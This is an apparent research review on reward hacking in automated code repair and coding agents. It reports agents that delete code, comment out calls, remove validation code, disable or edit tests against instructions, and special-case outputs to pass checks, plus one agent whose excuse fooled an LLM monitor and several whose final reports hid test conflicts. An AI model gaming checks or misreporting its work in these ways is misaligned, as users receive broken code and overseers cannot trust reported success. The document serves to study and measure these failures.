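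weight = score of the step ÷ average score in the rollout

Each step counts toward the average in proportion to the number of tokens the model wrote in it. Suppose an agent opens the invoicing file, comments out the tax call and runs the build, in three steps of equal length, and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. Dividing each score by the average, 0.6, gives weights of 1.5, 0.17 and 1.33. In the earlier example of a group with no genuine fix, this shortcut had an advantage of +1.29. With the weights, the advantage is +1.94 for opening the file, +0.22 for commenting out the call and +1.72 for running the build. Training still reinforces commenting out the call, but only about a sixth as strongly as it would without the weights. If the rollout has a negative advantage, the weights are reversed, so commenting out the call gets the largest penalty.

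This would address a weakness of the layered reward if the judge gives deletions low scores, but Li and colleagues do not report how it scored them. They report that correct repairs rose from 48.0% to 53.0% and that the average attempt shortened from 23.5 steps to 17.0. On the same 400 failures, the agent trained with step scores repaired 36 that the other agent did not, and the other agent repaired 16 that the first did not. A gap that large would be unlikely if the two agents were equally good (p ≈ 0.006). However, the test does not account for differences between training runs, and each configuration was trained only once.

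The full method raised correct repairs from 38.5% in the untrained model to 53.5% at the end of training, slightly above the 53.0% at the checkpoint in the table. At that checkpoint, 359 repairs compiled, but the judge rated 147 of them (about 41%) as not matching the reference repair. Some of these will be near misses or repairs with an unrelated change rather than shortcuts, and the judge makes errors in both directions. Still, a successful build was a poor sign that a repair was right, even though this agent had a semantic reward throughout its training.

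Adding step scores to the layered reward led the agent to produce 20 more correct repairs but only six fewer wrong ones that compiled. In net terms, most of the gain came from failures on which the agent trained with the layered reward alone had produced patches that did not compile.

### What longer training did at LinkedIn

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for LinkedIn's own repositories. The data set contains about 1,000 failures in several languages, including Java and Python. About 81% of the errors involved dependencies (outside packages that a project uses), such as missing or outdated packages. The system handles test failures as well as build failures, so its build evidently ran tests in at least some projects. In that respect, it checked more than the other two experiments did.

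The full system runs the build and then has an LLM judge check that the patch has not reduced test coverage. It was too slow for large-scale training, so Zhu and colleagues built a simplified version that reused saved copies of repositories and build states. They switched off the judge in this version, so the reward during training depended only on whether the build passed. They spot-checked patches by hand.

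Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B to imitate successful repair attempts, then applied GRPO in the simplified system. After 1,000 steps, the agent repaired 27% of the validation failures in that system, compared with 7% for the original model. On the test failures, it repaired 24%, compared with 17%. The test failures were the most recent, so these figures are the more cautious guide to performance on new work. The same training brought only marginal gains in the full system, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between the two environments. The judge is one of the differences, so it may also have rejected some patches that the simplified system rewarded, but they give no figures for this.

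Before training, the model searched for files, read them, edited them and then ran a build, much as a programmer might. After training, 71% of its tool calls ran the build and 14% upgraded a dependency. Zhu and colleagues compare this to the habits of an experienced engineer. Most of the failures were dependency problems, so upgrading a package was probably often the right repair.

They also say that the agent learned to rerun builds because LinkedIn's infrastructure was sometimes unstable. That is reasonable when a good patch fails by chance, but a rerun also gives a bad patch another opportunity to pass. LinkedIn's builds were noisy enough for this to matter. When the team went back to old failures, 40% of past fixes no longer built, and 1% of the failures had disappeared without any fix. They removed that 1% from the data and pinned dependency versions to make results more repeatable.

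When Zhu and colleagues extended training to 3,000 steps, the success rate rose to 65%, but the agent achieved this by removing validation code. They present this as a case of the agent exploiting its reward, and they recommend stronger rewards, such as ones that include an LLM judge. They do not say what the validation code checked, which set of failures the 65% refers to, or how many of the successes depended on the removal. The result is therefore good evidence that the behaviour appeared, but readers can infer little from it about how widespread the behaviour was. The success rate could not serve as a warning, because the 3,000-step agent was by far the team's best on the reward they were tracking.

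LinkedIn also ran a nine-day live comparison, using the model trained only by imitation instead of this agent. That model's success rate was 17% lower, in relative terms, than that of GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI. The two had scored 12.3% and 15.1% offline, a relative gap of 18.5%, so the offline test predicted the live result well. The live comparison does not show how an agent trained on build results would behave in production.

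### Why one model collapsed and the others did not

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Sun and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues (LinkedIn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to repair | Self-contained C++ snippets | Large C and C++ repositories | Repositories in several languages |
| Model size (parameters) | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 32 billion |
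| Form of the repair | Writes the corrected code in one go | Edits files over up to 50 steps | Edits files over up to 30 steps |
| Build-only training | One pass, eight attempts per snippet | Roughly 15,000 rollouts | 32,000 rollouts, later 96,000 |
| Outcome | Almost total deletion | Early rise in compiling, no gain in correct repairs | Gains at first, then removal of validation code |

(The rollout counts are the number of training steps multiplied by the rollouts in each step.)

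The form of the task probably explains a good deal. A model that writes out a whole snippet can leave out the faulty part, and no other code depends on the snippet. In a repository, deleting a function can break the build elsewhere if other files call it, so the agent has to find a deletion that still lets the build pass. Commenting out a single call, as in the tax example, usually meets that condition, so it is only a modest obstacle.

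Training length is the other strong candidate. The LinkedIn team reported the removal of validation code only for the run of 96,000 rollouts, and they described the agent favourably after 32,000. Li and colleagues' build-only run covered about half as many rollouts as that, so their agent might have settled on a shortcut with more training. However, rollouts from different systems are not equivalent, and the small model needed only one pass through its data.

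Model size also fits the pattern, since the smallest model collapsed most completely. But that model began with 49.9% genuine fixes on its snippets, while Li and colleagues' model began with 38.5% correct repairs on much harder failures. If a low success rate were enough to push a model into deletion, Li and colleagues' model should have been more at risk.

A less obvious difference is how firmly training held the model near its starting point. Both teams penalised drift from the original model, but Li and colleagues weighted the penalty ten times as heavily (0.01 against 0.001). The stronger penalty might have slowed a move towards deletion. But several other settings also differed, including Li and colleagues' learning rate, which was three times as high and might have sped up such a move.

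No one has varied these factors one at a time. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model as an agent in repositories, or the larger model on snippets, would help separate the effects of model and task. The experiments so far show that a build-only reward can lead to wholesale deletion, but doesn't always do so within a typical research run.

### Apps that build and show a blank page

*BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) covers code generation, not repair, but with the same kind of reward. The researchers trained models to write small web applications from a user's description. In one run, they rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters using only a compiler and a linter, a program that flags suspicious or badly styled code. The share of its applications that compiled rose to about 74%, while their visual quality, which a separate model judged from screenshots, stopped improving.

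Yang and colleagues print the code for one of the applications, which was meant to help farmers plan crop rotation. The code begins with a plausible heading and two labelled boxes for numbers, then breaks down into meaningless words. It passed the checks, but the browser displayed a blank page.

In this experiment, a program counted as compiling only if it also loaded in a browser and produced a screenshot without an error. A blank page passes that test because the checker had no description of what the page should contain. Running a program adds little to compiling it unless the checker also compares the output with an expected result.

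The remedy was the same as in the repair experiments. Quality improved again when Yang and colleagues added an LLM judge that read the code and assessed whether it did the task. Another judge that looked at the screenshots helped with layout and spacing but was not essential.

Adding a semantic reward also seems to have helped the code to compile. With the judges in place, most of the training methods in the study reached compile rates of 88% to 94%, compared with 74% without them. Li and colleagues similarly found that the compile rate became steadier once the judge's verdict counted. Sun and colleagues saw the opposite. Their model reached 97% by deleting code, and adding the judge lowered the rate to 81.9%. The results may differ because deletion reliably makes a snippet compile, whereas a web application has to contain something, and a model that no longer follows the task writes broken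 code.

Yang and colleagues used one random seed for most runs, and they do not count the blank applications. The example shows what the failure looked like, and the stalled quality scores suggest it was common.

### Rewards for resemblance and for small edits

Some researchers skip the build and reward a patch for resembling the developer's. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GitHub bug reports without running any code. A patch in the wrong format received −1. Any other patch received between 0 and 1, according to how closely its text matched the developer's. When they instead gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the average reward stayed near zero, because a correct patch can take too many forms.

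Deleting code no longer earns the maximum reward, but the text of a patch does not reliably show how it behaves. In the tax example, the developer's line is `rate = tax_rate(inv.region, inv.year);`. Under Wei and colleagues' comparison method, the commented-out call, `// rate = tax_rate(inv.region);`, has a similarity of 0.81 to that line. A correct repair that first stores the year in a variable, `const int y = inv.year; rate = tax_rate(inv.region, y);`, scores only 0.67. Their reward compares whole patches, so the exact values would differ, but the order could easily be the same. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that comparing text may discourage the model from exploring other repairs that work equally well.

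*SLMFix* (Fu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rewards programs in languages such as SQL and the automation language Ansible both for passing a static checker, which examines code without running it, and for closely matching the structure of a reference program. The reward is a weighted average of the two scores, and the weight on structural similarity grows as more of the model's programs pass the checker. The reward therefore relies less on this shallow check as it becomes less informative.

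For Ansible, the resemblance score is the share of the reference program's settings that also appear in the model's version with the same values. The score therefore discourages shortcuts that delete settings, but it does not penalise adding an unwanted setting to an existing task. Fu and colleagues found that structural similarity agreed with test results a little over 75% of the time.

Another approach is to reward small edits. *QiMeng-PRepair* reports that training on test results alone made repairs more accurate but much larger. On faults in Verilog, a hardware design language, the pass rate of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of repairs that passed and were no larger than the reference repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. The proposed reward penalises each passing repair more heavily the larger its edit is relative to the other passing repairs in the group.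 With this reward, 68.7% of repairs passed, and 68.1% both passed and were no larger than the reference.

*PAFT* (2026) describes a way to get smaller edits without a reward. The model learns to imitate developers' fixes, with extra signals that mark which original code it should preserve. This kind of approach teaches the model to delete code only to the extent that the developers did.

A reward for small edits could favour a stub or a deletion if it were paired with a build instead of a test suite. *QiMeng-PRepair* measures edits in lines. In the tax example, the genuine fix, the commented-out call and the early return each change one line, while the stub that replaces the whole function changes five. The penalty would therefore discourage the stub, which is the most conspicuous shortcut, but would treat the two subtler ones the same as the fix.

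The order changes when the genuine fix is longer. If a build fails because a function is missing, an empty function with the right name takes a line or two, while a real one may take dozens. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains four genuine fixes of three lines each and four deletions of one line each. All eight build, so a build-only reward scores them equally and training changes nothing. Adding the edit penalty gives the deletions an advantage of +1 and the genuine fixes −1. As with partial credit, making the penalty smaller would not help.

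*QiMeng-PRepair* applies the penalty only once enough of the group's repairs are correct, meaning that they pass the tests. This keeps the model from making tiny edits that do not work. If a repair only had to build to count as correct, a group made up entirely of deletions would pass the threshold, and the penalty would then favour the shortest deletion.

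## Patch audits: how many repairs that pass their checks are wrong

Automated repair tools were passing tests by deleting code years before anyone trained a language model on build results. They tried small edits one at a time, ran the tests on each result and stopped when one passed, without learning from a reward. When researchers audited the accepted patches, they found that most were wrong and nearly all removed code. Later audits of language-model patches on the most widely used benchmark have found lower rates of wrong patches, mostly between 10% and 20%.

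### How GenProg searches

GenProg, a repair tool for C programs, starts from a program that passes some tests and fails at least one. It makes variants by deleting statements or copying in statements from elsewhere in the same code, and scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. It then edits the best variants, repeating the process until one passes every test. GenProg cannot write a new line of code or change a variable within an existing line.

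The score gives the search little guidance. For most defects in GenProg's main benchmark, the faulty program already passes every test but one, so the score can improve only when a patch passes them all. Until then, the search is close to random. A related tool, RSRepair, uses plain random search, and its developers reported that it found patches in fewer attempts than GenProg.

GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs, and the developers of another tool, AE, reported 54 on the same set. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the patches and inspected those that passed. For a third tool, RSRepair, they inspected at most five patches per defect.

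| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible (really pass the tests) | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible and equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

(A deletion here means removing one statement or block, or inserting a single return or exit.)

Most of the reported patches had only appeared to pass their tests, because the scripts that ran those tests were faulty. For libtiff, a library for TIFF images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which normally means that it ran without an error. Of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches, 137 produced wrong output on the test inputs. Checking only the exit code is a shallow test of execution, and is probably the closest the older tools came to a build-only check.

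For the PHP interpreter, the script that marked each test was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's set-up ran it on the patched interpreter. A patch that broke the interpreter could therefore also break the script that should have rejected it, and GenProg's random search produced such patches without being designed to. Only 29 of its 196 PHP patches were plausible.

Qi and colleagues then repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, GenProg produced no patches, so the stronger tests stopped the wrong patches but did not help it find correct ones.

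### A deleted security check

One of the libtiff defects was in a check against integer overflow, which happens when the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it. The developers had written the check incorrectly, so it sometimes stopped the program when nothing was wrong. The test suite had a test that triggered this mistake, but none with an input that the check should stop.

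GenProg and AE both removed the check. All the tests then passed, including the one that had failed, because none of them depended on the check. But the patches restored a known vulnerability from an earlier version of libtiff, which a remote attacker could use to run their own code. A correct repair would have kept the check and fixed the condition that triggered it.

Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary features. The failing test was often the only one that used the faulty feature, so a tool could pass the whole suite by disabling that feature. One such patch left a program unable to decompress non-zero files. A limited test suite may be enough for human developers, who know what the feature is for and want it to work, but GenProg had no information about the program's purpose beyond the tests.

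### Kali, a tool that only removes functionality

Qi and colleagues built Kali to find out how much of GenProg's success needed anything more than deletion. Kali can only force a condition to be always true or always false, insert a return statement, or delete a statement. These edits resemble the shortcuts in the tax example, since inserting `return 0` at the top of a function turns it into a stub.

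Kali ranks the statements most likely to be involved in the failure and works through the top 500. It tries all the forced conditions first, then the returns, then the deletions, and accepts a patch if every test passes. No defect had more than 1,700 candidate patches, compared with tens of thousands for the earlier tools.

On the 105 defects, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for three. GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two. Kali was wrong on 24 of its 27 defects, but if a tool that can only remove functionality matches the others, passing the benchmark's tests is poor evidence that a tool can repair programs. A deletion-only baseline would be just as useful for broken builds, because it would show how high a build rate an agent could reach with no skill at repair.

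Kali repaired three defects correctly, and for two of them the developers had also deleted an `if` statement. Qi and colleagues point out that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of functionality. They also found that even Kali's wrong patches often changed the same line as the developer's fix, and they suggest using such patches to locate faults.

Java repair tools had the same problem. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes Java versions of GenProg and Kali that stopped at the first passing patch. Qi and colleagues cite results for these two tools and a third, in which only 8 of 42 passing patches were undoubtedly correct.

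### Held-out tests and forbidden edits

Qi and colleagues wrote a new test for each wrong patch after seeing it. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, instead separated the tests in advance. They gave the repair tool one set and checked its patches for overfitting on another, independently developed set.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of small programs in which patches did better on held-out tests when the repair tool had worked with a stronger test set. Reducing patches to their smallest form did not eliminate overfitting, which is a further reason to doubt that rewarding small edits would prevent shortcuts. Novice programmers also wrote overfitting patches, which passed the tests they were given but were wrong.

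*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) collects overfitting rates from several studies. It reports that Le and colleagues (2018) found that 73% to 81% of patches were overfitting on two benchmarks of C programs, IntroClass and CodeFlaws. It gives a rate of 92% to 98% for the three tools that Qi and colleagues examined.

The second range seems to count every defect that a tool attempted, including those for which it produced no passing patch. RSRepair had no correct patch for 22 of 24 defects (92%), and GenProg had none for 103 of 105 (98%). Based on the table, 95% of GenProg's passing patches were wrong, compared with 91% of RSRepair's and 89% of AE's. The correction is small, but someone deciding whether to trust a passing patch needs to know the share of passing patches that are wrong.

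Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, proposed a list of suspicious edits that a repair tool may not make, such as deleting a control statement or inserting an early exit. The rules don't depend on the particular program, so developers can add them to an existing search-based repair tool.

The rules also reject some correct repairs. By Qi and colleagues' counts, a broader ban on every patch equivalent to a single deletion would have blocked 99 of GenProg's 105 wrong plausible patches, but also all five of its correct ones. Tan and colleagues' rules are narrower and should block fewer correct patches. A ban on deletions makes more sense for a tool that can write other kinds of correct fixes than for GenProg, whose plausible patches were nearly all equivalent to deletions.

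### Google's Passerine

Language models can write new code, which removes the main limit on GenProg. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, tested an agent called Passerine on 178 bugs from Google's internal tracker. Passerine used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model with no extra training for repair, and made 20 attempts at each bug. The researchers then judged by hand whether the passing patches were semantically equivalent to the developer's fix, meaning that they behaved the same way.

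| Source of the bug report | Bugs | At least one plausible patch | At least one equivalent patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detectors of memory and threading errors | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) |
| Automatic detector of order-dependent tests | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) |
| People | 78 | 20 (26%) | 14 (18%) |

The gap is widest for order-dependent tests, which pass or fail depending on which tests ran before them. A correct fix removes that dependence, but Rondon and colleagues counted a patch as plausible if the tests passed in the single order given in the bug report. They concede that this may be too lenient. Trying other orders might have rejected more of the wrong patches.

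For bugs that people reported, the check was the developer's test, which Passerine had no access to. Few patches passed it, but most of the bugs with a passing patch also had one equivalent to the developer's fix. The contrast suggests that the quality of the check matters at least as much as the model, since the same model produced both results.

These figures count bugs rather than patches. A bug with ten passing patches goes in the last column even if only one of them is equivalent to the developer's, so someone who picked a passing patch at random could do worse than the table implies. However, a patch can be acceptable without being equivalent to the developer's.

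### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from issues in open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and a copy of the code, and its patch counts as a solution if it passes tests the agent has not seen. An early audit covered 251 patches that GPT-4 wrote using an agent called SWE-agent. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), 12.75% of them were incorrect but still passed the tests.

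Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. The patches were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that human reviewers had screened. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

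They then looked for differences that no existing test would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch and the developer's fix and asks it for tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It found such tests for 29.6% of the patches. Many of these patches changed how the program handled a special case or added behaviour that the developer's fix did not have.

One patch resembles the libtiff case. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were real numbers. The developers corrected the check for an imaginary part. CodeStory's patch instead skipped the check when evaluation was off. This removed the false error but also let the library accept points with imaginary coordinates, a case the original tests did not cover.

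A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of the differing patches. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong and that these inflate the agents' scores by about six percentage points. They counted none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. Counting them all as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%.

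*SWE-ABS*, an audit from March 2026, covers more agents. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. First they traced which lines affect the developer's change or depend on it, and had a language model write tests for any of those lines that no existing test reached. Then they had a model write subtly wrong patches that passed the tests, and added tests to reject them. They also loosened tests that required details of the developer's implementation.

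The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 highest-scoring agents. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% of tasks solved to 62.2%, and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, and an EPAM agent with Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 76.8% to 63.8%. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

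In one task, an agent had to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The developer's fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would fail if somebody stored the password as a number. This fault is real but much less serious than restoring a security hole, and each counts as one wrong patch.

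The 11% and the 20% measure different things. Wang and colleagues inspected patches by hand and left the doubtful ones out of their estimate, while Yu and colleagues counted every patch that failed a new test as wrong. Wu and colleagues decline to pool rates like these for that reason. Both audits examined patches that had already passed tests, so their rates do not apply to repairs that only had to build.

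### When more than one behaviour is acceptable

For the 51 undecided patches, the issue left the right behaviour open. One patch was for a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, where saving a figure to a file could crash because the figure held a link to its window. CodeStory's patch dropped the link on saving and left it empty on loading, while the developer's fix kept it available after loading. The issue did not specify which behaviour users needed, and Wang and colleagues found nothing in the project to settle it.

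Stricter tests can make this problem worse, because they may reject patches whose behaviour is acceptable but differs from the developer's. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a revision of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 tasks. The revision changed 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests required particular wording, types, orderings or edge cases that the task never specified. Yu and colleagues tried to loosen such tests, but some of the patches they rejected may still have failed only because of unstated requirements.

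Comparing a patch's text with the developer's is not a reliable way to judge whether it is correct. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct differed in form from the developer's. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes two common alternatives: the people who built a tool label its patches by hand, or they run independent tests generated by another program. Labelling by hand risks bias, and generated tests can reject a patch only if they include an input on which it fails.

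Even careful reviewers can disagree about whether a patch is correct. Three Java repair tools produced the same patch for a charting bug in which a copied data series kept out-of-date minimum and maximum values. The developer cleared the values when making the copy, while the tools' patch recalculated them in a different function. Ye and colleagues report that one team had labelled the patch correct, another overfitting and a third unknown, and that a panel of independent engineers had called it overfitting. The second and third teams agreed that it was correct after discussing it by email. In the same study, automatically generated tests exposed ten patches that earlier researchers had wrongly labelled correct.

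Wu and colleagues recommend reporting uncertain cases separately instead of assigning them to either group. A range of 11% to 31% is less tidy than a single figure, but it shows the uncertainty that either end alone would hide. The uncertainty could be greater for a broken build, since there may be no issue text, only a compiler error.

### What leads a tool to a wrong patch

An audit can measure how many accepted patches are wrong, but it usually cannot show why the tool produced them. GenProg is an exception because its whole procedure is known. Its accepted patches often deleted code because deletion was one of its few possible edits and often happened to pass the checks, not because it had learned to prefer deletion.

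With a language model, the same deletion could come from misunderstanding the code or from training on a build-only reward. Many wrong patches on SWE-bench do not look like shortcuts. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 77, the difference came from behaviour the agent had added in 21 cases and from a change it had left out in only four. Failing to convert a password to text, for example, is more likely an oversight than an attempt to satisfy a test.

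Agents on SWE-bench also have less opportunity to exploit the tests, because they cannot see the final tests while they work. GenProg ran the deciding tests on every candidate patch and kept those that passed. This difference may explain part of the fall in wrong patches from about 90% to between 10% and 30%, along with the models' greater skill. Like GenProg, an agent repairing a build can run the deciding check repeatedly, up to its step limit.

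Finding the cause requires evidence from before the patch was finished. Researchers can train the same model under different rewards, as Sun and colleagues did, or read the steps an agent took to see whether it tried a genuine fix before taking a shortcut.

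## Agent trials: how often coding agents take shortcuts to pass a check

People who test a finished coding agent usually do not know what its developer rewarded in training, so they can only give it a task with a check and examine how it passes. In the trial closest to build repair, the best agent got 63% of the Java projects to compile and pass their tests, but about one in six of those passing attempts failed a further check meant to expose deleted code and disabled tests. When tests contradicted the task, the rate of shortcuts ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the model and its instructions.

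### Java projects that stop building after an upgrade

Moving an old Java program to a newer version of Java can break its build. May, Misra and colleagues (2025) used such upgrades to test agents in *FreshBrew*. They started with 30,000 popular projects and kept 228 that build and pass their tests on Java 8, fail on Java 17, and have tests that run at least half the code. An agent had up to 100 steps to read and edit files, search the web and run the build, which here includes the tests.

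A migration succeeds only if the project compiles, all the original tests pass unmodified, and line coverage falls by no more than five percentage points. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run at least once.

Suppose a program has 1,000 lines and its tests run 700 of them, so coverage is 70%. One module does not work on Java 17, and the tests run 180 of its 200 lines. If the agent switches off that module's tests, the remaining tests run 520 lines, so coverage drops to 52% and the migration fails.

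May and colleagues also expect coverage to drop when an agent deletes a module. But deletion removes the module's lines from the total too, so the drop can be much smaller. In the example, after the agent deletes the module and its tests, the remaining tests run 520 of 800 lines, or 65%, which is just within the limit. If the tests had run only 100 of the module's lines, deleting it would have raised coverage to 75%. The rule is therefore better at exposing disabled tests than deleted code.

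May and colleagues chose the limit on coverage loss by auditing 50 migration attempts and classifying each as legitimate or reward hacking. The legitimate attempts lost less than 2.5 points of coverage. Losses above five points consistently came from shortcuts, but many shortcuts lost less than that and could not be distinguished from legitimate changes by coverage alone. The number of attempts that fail the coverage check is therefore a minimum count of shortcuts.

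The table shows how many of the 228 projects passed each stage on Java 17. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of test-passing attempts that failed on coverage.

| Model or tool | Compiled | Also passed the tests | Also kept coverage | Lost at the coverage stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 15% |
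| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 52.2% | 36.9% | 27.8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% | 22% |
| OpenRewrite (fixed rules, no language model) | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

About 25 of 144 projects failed at the last stage for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent should rarely lose that much coverage while every original test still runs, so the test stage was probably looser in practice than the written rule. The same model lost only 8% in a different agent framework, but each result comes from a single run. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so 52.3% is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

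May and colleagues describe three cases of what they call reward hacking. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash excluded two failing tests from the build. In another, GPT-4.1 made a test skip itself on newer versions of Java. That test relied on an internal detail of Java 8, so the program itself may have been fine. In the third, o3-mini fixed the compilation errors but ignored an error in the test log. An important business component no longer worked, but the test passed because the application caught the error. This case looks more like an oversight, since the agent disabled nothing, yet it is the only one in which the program had clearly stopped working properly.

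### Counting tests instead of measuring coverage

*MigrationBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the same kind of upgrade but uses different safeguards. The project must build and pass its tests, and the compiled files must be in Java 17's format. Test method names must stay the same, and the number of tests run must not fall.

These rules would probably have caught the two excluded tests, because fewer tests would have run. They might have missed the test that skipped itself, because it kept its name, and they would not have caught the broken business component. Coverage, by contrast, may barely change when a few tests are removed from a large project. The two safeguards would work well together, though neither can detect a change in behaviour that no test checks.

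On 300 of the harder projects, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 met all these conditions 71.67% of the time. When Liu and colleagues dropped the test requirements and asked only for compilation to Java 17, the rate rose to 97.67%. The difference is 78 projects, or 27% of those that compiled.

This is the most direct measure in these trials of how far a build-only check can overstate success. It doesn't measure how often agents took shortcuts, because the 78 include projects where the agent may have been trying to repair a failing test properly when it ran out of turns. Some of the projects that met every condition may also be wrong, since the median project in this set has only 8.5 test cases. Liu and colleagues describe their conditions as an approximation of unchanged behaviour.

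### Tests that no honest solution can pass

In most trials, somebody has to judge whether an attempt was a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tasks in which passing the tests requires breaking the specification. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of short algorithmic problems, and had a language model alter the tests. One version changes a single expected value so that it contradicts the written task. The other keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different result. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that the developers' fix or the unchanged code could pass.

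The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to change them and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short problems whose tests contained one wrong value. The agents may find it harder to recognise a bad test in a large repository.

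On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which does not change the program's behaviour. GPT-5 and o3 also edited tests, but they often added special behaviour to the program itself.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make Django, a web framework, stop using outdated names for two database settings. It first wrote a correct change. When the altered test failed, the model made Django prefer an outdated name again and justified this as backward compatibility. An LLM monitor accepted the explanation. The researchers could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

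Small changes to the set-up had large effects, though not for every model:

| Change | Result on the contradictory tasks |
|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of the loosest, short problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, and o3 from over 85% to 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones, SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help, SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
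| Several submissions with feedback instead of one, SWE-bench | The average over all models rose from 33% to 38% |

Hiding the tests brought the rate of shortcuts close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. A build repair agent could hardly work this way, because it needs the compiler's errors to find the fault. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from tampering with them, but the agents could still take other shortcuts.

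### The same test on newer models

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested the same idea with models from 2026 and 20 small Python tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The models were instructed to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but were also told that a solution had to pass all the tests to be accepted. Each model made 120 attempts.

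| Model | Shortcuts | Of these, edited the test file | Of these, explained the conflict clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 467 shortcuts, 440 changed the solution itself, so the program no longer met its specification. In one, the agent dropped a required rule. In another, it kept a correct algorithm but returned the wrong answer for the exact input in the bad test. The agents acknowledged the conflict in their recorded reasoning for 97% of the shortcuts, but explained it clearly in their final reports for only 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it beforehand, so what a model says it would do is little help in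 choosing a repair agent.

These agents may have taken shortcuts because their instructions conflicted and they gave priority to the acceptance condition. In a follow-up, Ozer and Nti told the agents to put the specification first, leave a contradictory test failing and explain why, and added that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models then took a shortcut in any of 280 attempts, which supports this explanation. However, the tasks were tiny, and similar instructions in *ImpossibleBench* worked far better on short problems than in repositories.

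*BaitBench* (2026) is another reason to be cautious about relying on instructions. Its tasks involve building machine-learning models, and each contains a planted shortcut. LLM judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, 76.1%. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

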